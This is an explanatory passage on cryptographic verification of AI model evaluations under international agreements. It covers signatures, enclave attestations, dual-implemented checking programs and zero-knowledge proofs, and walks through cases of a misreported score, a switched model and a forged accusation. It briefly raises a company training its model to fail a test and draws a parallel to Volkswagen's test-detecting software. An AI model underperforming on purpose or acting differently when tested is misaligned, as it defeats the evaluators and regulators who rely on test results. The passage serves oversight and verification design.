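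ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic recently posted new quantum algorithms for a family of these problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Still, a record that must last 30 years should not depend on one family of problems. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun et al., 2026) drafts a way to combine ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature. After the December findings, a better partner might be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions.

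The commitments need less attention because NIST's draft plan would keep approving symmetric methods of at least 128-bit strength, including the usual hash functions.

Attestations are harder to update because most enclave chips now in use sign with elliptic-curve keys that a software update can't replace. The staff should add a post-quantum signature to each attestation on the day of the test. Someone who broke the chip's signature method years later could then forge an attestation but not the staff's signature on it. The staff could also re-sign the whole log every few years with the best method available. An old record would stay credible as long as the staff re-signed the log each time before anyone broke the previous method.

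### How the panel can trust the checking program

Google's verifier accepted a false proof, so the panel can't assume that its own program works. Both states should be able to read all the source code. A program that compares two signed statements might be a few hundred lines long, which an expert can read in a day. A zero-knowledge verifier is much longer, and the experts also have to examine the circuit.

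Two teams should write the program separately from the same specification, and the panel should accept an accusation only if both versions return "proved". A mistake in one version could then delay a true accusation but would not convict anyone. Both teams could still misread an unclear sentence in the same way, so the specification needs worked examples.

States that read the source code also need to check that the panel is running the same code. A reproducible build makes this possible, because the same source code always compiles to an identical file. Each state can compile the program on its own computers and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the panel's copy. Schnabl and colleagues take a similar approach to the test itself, publishing the enclave's image and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the environment.

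For circuits, experts can go further and prove mathematically that the circuit matches the rule. Let R(x, w) mean that the public data x and the secret data w satisfy the written rule, and let C(x, w) mean that the circuit accepts them. The experts need to prove two statements for every possible x and w:

C(x, w) ⇒ R(x, w)

R(x, w) ⇒ C(x, w)

The circuit must never accept a false accusation, which protects the accused, and never reject a true one, which protects the accuser. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can confirm both properties. A circuit that didn't check the item numbers would lack the first property, since it would accept data that counts one correct answer twice. But people have to write R, the specification the circuit is checked against, and if they leave out something that the states intended, the proof won't reveal the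 omission.

The last safeguard is a file of test accusations whose correct results are public. Most of the false ones should be true accusations with one change, such as a different session number, a repeated item or a receipt from the wrong day. Others should show honest accidents, such as a lost connection or the same weights in another file format. Each state should also add secret cases and reveal them only after the programmers have finished. The program has to get every case right, but passing doesn't show that nobody can fool it. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a NIST contest could try to break proposed verification systems. A prize for a false accusation that the program accepts would be a cheap way to start.

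If someone finds a mistake in the program after a conviction, the staff should run the corrected program on the case file. A different result should reopen the case.

### A misreported score

In the multiple-choice test, the company signed a score of 0.62, but the institute's own marking gave 0.81. The limit for a sale was 0.70.

The institute files the company's signed score, the roots of the trees that hold the items and the answers, and receipts for all three from the day of the test. It adds two zero-knowledge proofs, from separately written systems, that the answers earn at least 700 marks. The panel learns that the score was at or above the limit, but not the exact score, any item or any answer.

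The panel can rule that the signed score was false and that the company may not sell the model. To decide whether to punish the company as well, the panel checks the attested record. If the enclave ran the code both sides had approved, the fault was probably in code the institute had a chance to inspect, and the panel might only cancel the score. If the enclave ran different code, the panel has much more reason to suspect the company.

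### A switched model

In the original accusation, a model that scored 12% on the test seemed to score 60% when customers used it. Suppose the agreement requires the company to sell only the tested model, run it in enclaves that attest to each reply, and log every update before releasing it.

The institute can ask the public service any question, such as the capital of Peru, instead of sending test items, because the attestation covers the weights that produced the reply. The reply comes with the hash 9c07…, but the company committed to a41f… before the test. The institute files the commitment, its receipt and the attested reply. To rule out a forged attestation, the staff can buy an account and ask a question themselves.

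The panel learns two hashes. If the log contains no update, the panel can rule that the company sold a model it had not submitted for testing, but not yet that the company meant to deceive anyone, since an employee might have loaded the wrong file.

If the hashes match, the panel should dismiss the charge of switching models, but the gap in scores would remain unexplained. The institute might have chosen unrepresentative items, or the company might have trained its model to fail the test. A retest with new items would help show which.

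The largest models may not fit in current enclaves. In that case, the staff could witness the institute querying the public service and order the company to prove that its committed weights produced the answers. If the company refused, the panel could find only that it had broken its duty to respond, unless the agreement allowed a stronger conclusion.

### A false accusation

In this case, the company reported its score honestly. Three months after the test, someone steals the company's signing key for the institute. The institute uses the key to sign the root of an invented set of answers and makes a valid zero-knowledge proof about them.

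The checking program still returns "not proved", because the false root has no receipts from the day of the test. The institute could register the false root now, but the date would be three months too late. The company's key has now signed two different roots for the same session, and without the date rule the panel would take them for contradictory signatures and convict the company.

The panel may also be able to prove that the institute filed a false record. At the end of the test, both parties signed the root of the full transcript, which includes the company's real message about its answers. When the company opens that message, the panel can see that the institute's signed case file contradicts the transcript the institute signed. The panel can rule on this having seen only hashes, but it can't tell from this evidence who stole the key or whether the institute's leaders knew.

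### Whether states would let software decide guilt

States may refuse to accept a computer program's verdict that they cheated, however small its error rate, and they have good reason to be wary. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on faulty accounting software. Many insisted that the software was wrong but could not get the records they needed to show it.

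The best reply is that the program would settle only one fact, such as whether a registered key signed a false score. The tribunal would still decide whether anyone intended it, how serious it was and what should follow. Bicakci divides the work similarly for grants, where the attested record shows what the model produced and a human panel decides.

Proving intent usually requires other evidence. In the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, which Scaramuzza and colleagues cite as a precedent, the company had programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during laboratory tests. Measurements could show that the cars polluted more on the road, but not who had ordered the software or why. For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, and a panel could use both to investigate intent.

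This division of work would fail if the agreement attached an automatic penalty to the result "proved", because the program would then in effect decide guilt. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The panel should therefore order each penalty itself, after the accused has had a chance to challenge the keys, the dates, the program and the written rule. Unlike the British defendants, the accused could run the program on its own computers.

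Judges with full discretion could also ignore a valid proof for political reasons. The agreement could require them to give written reasons for rejecting a result of "proved". Other states could then run the same case file and decide whether those reasons were convincing.
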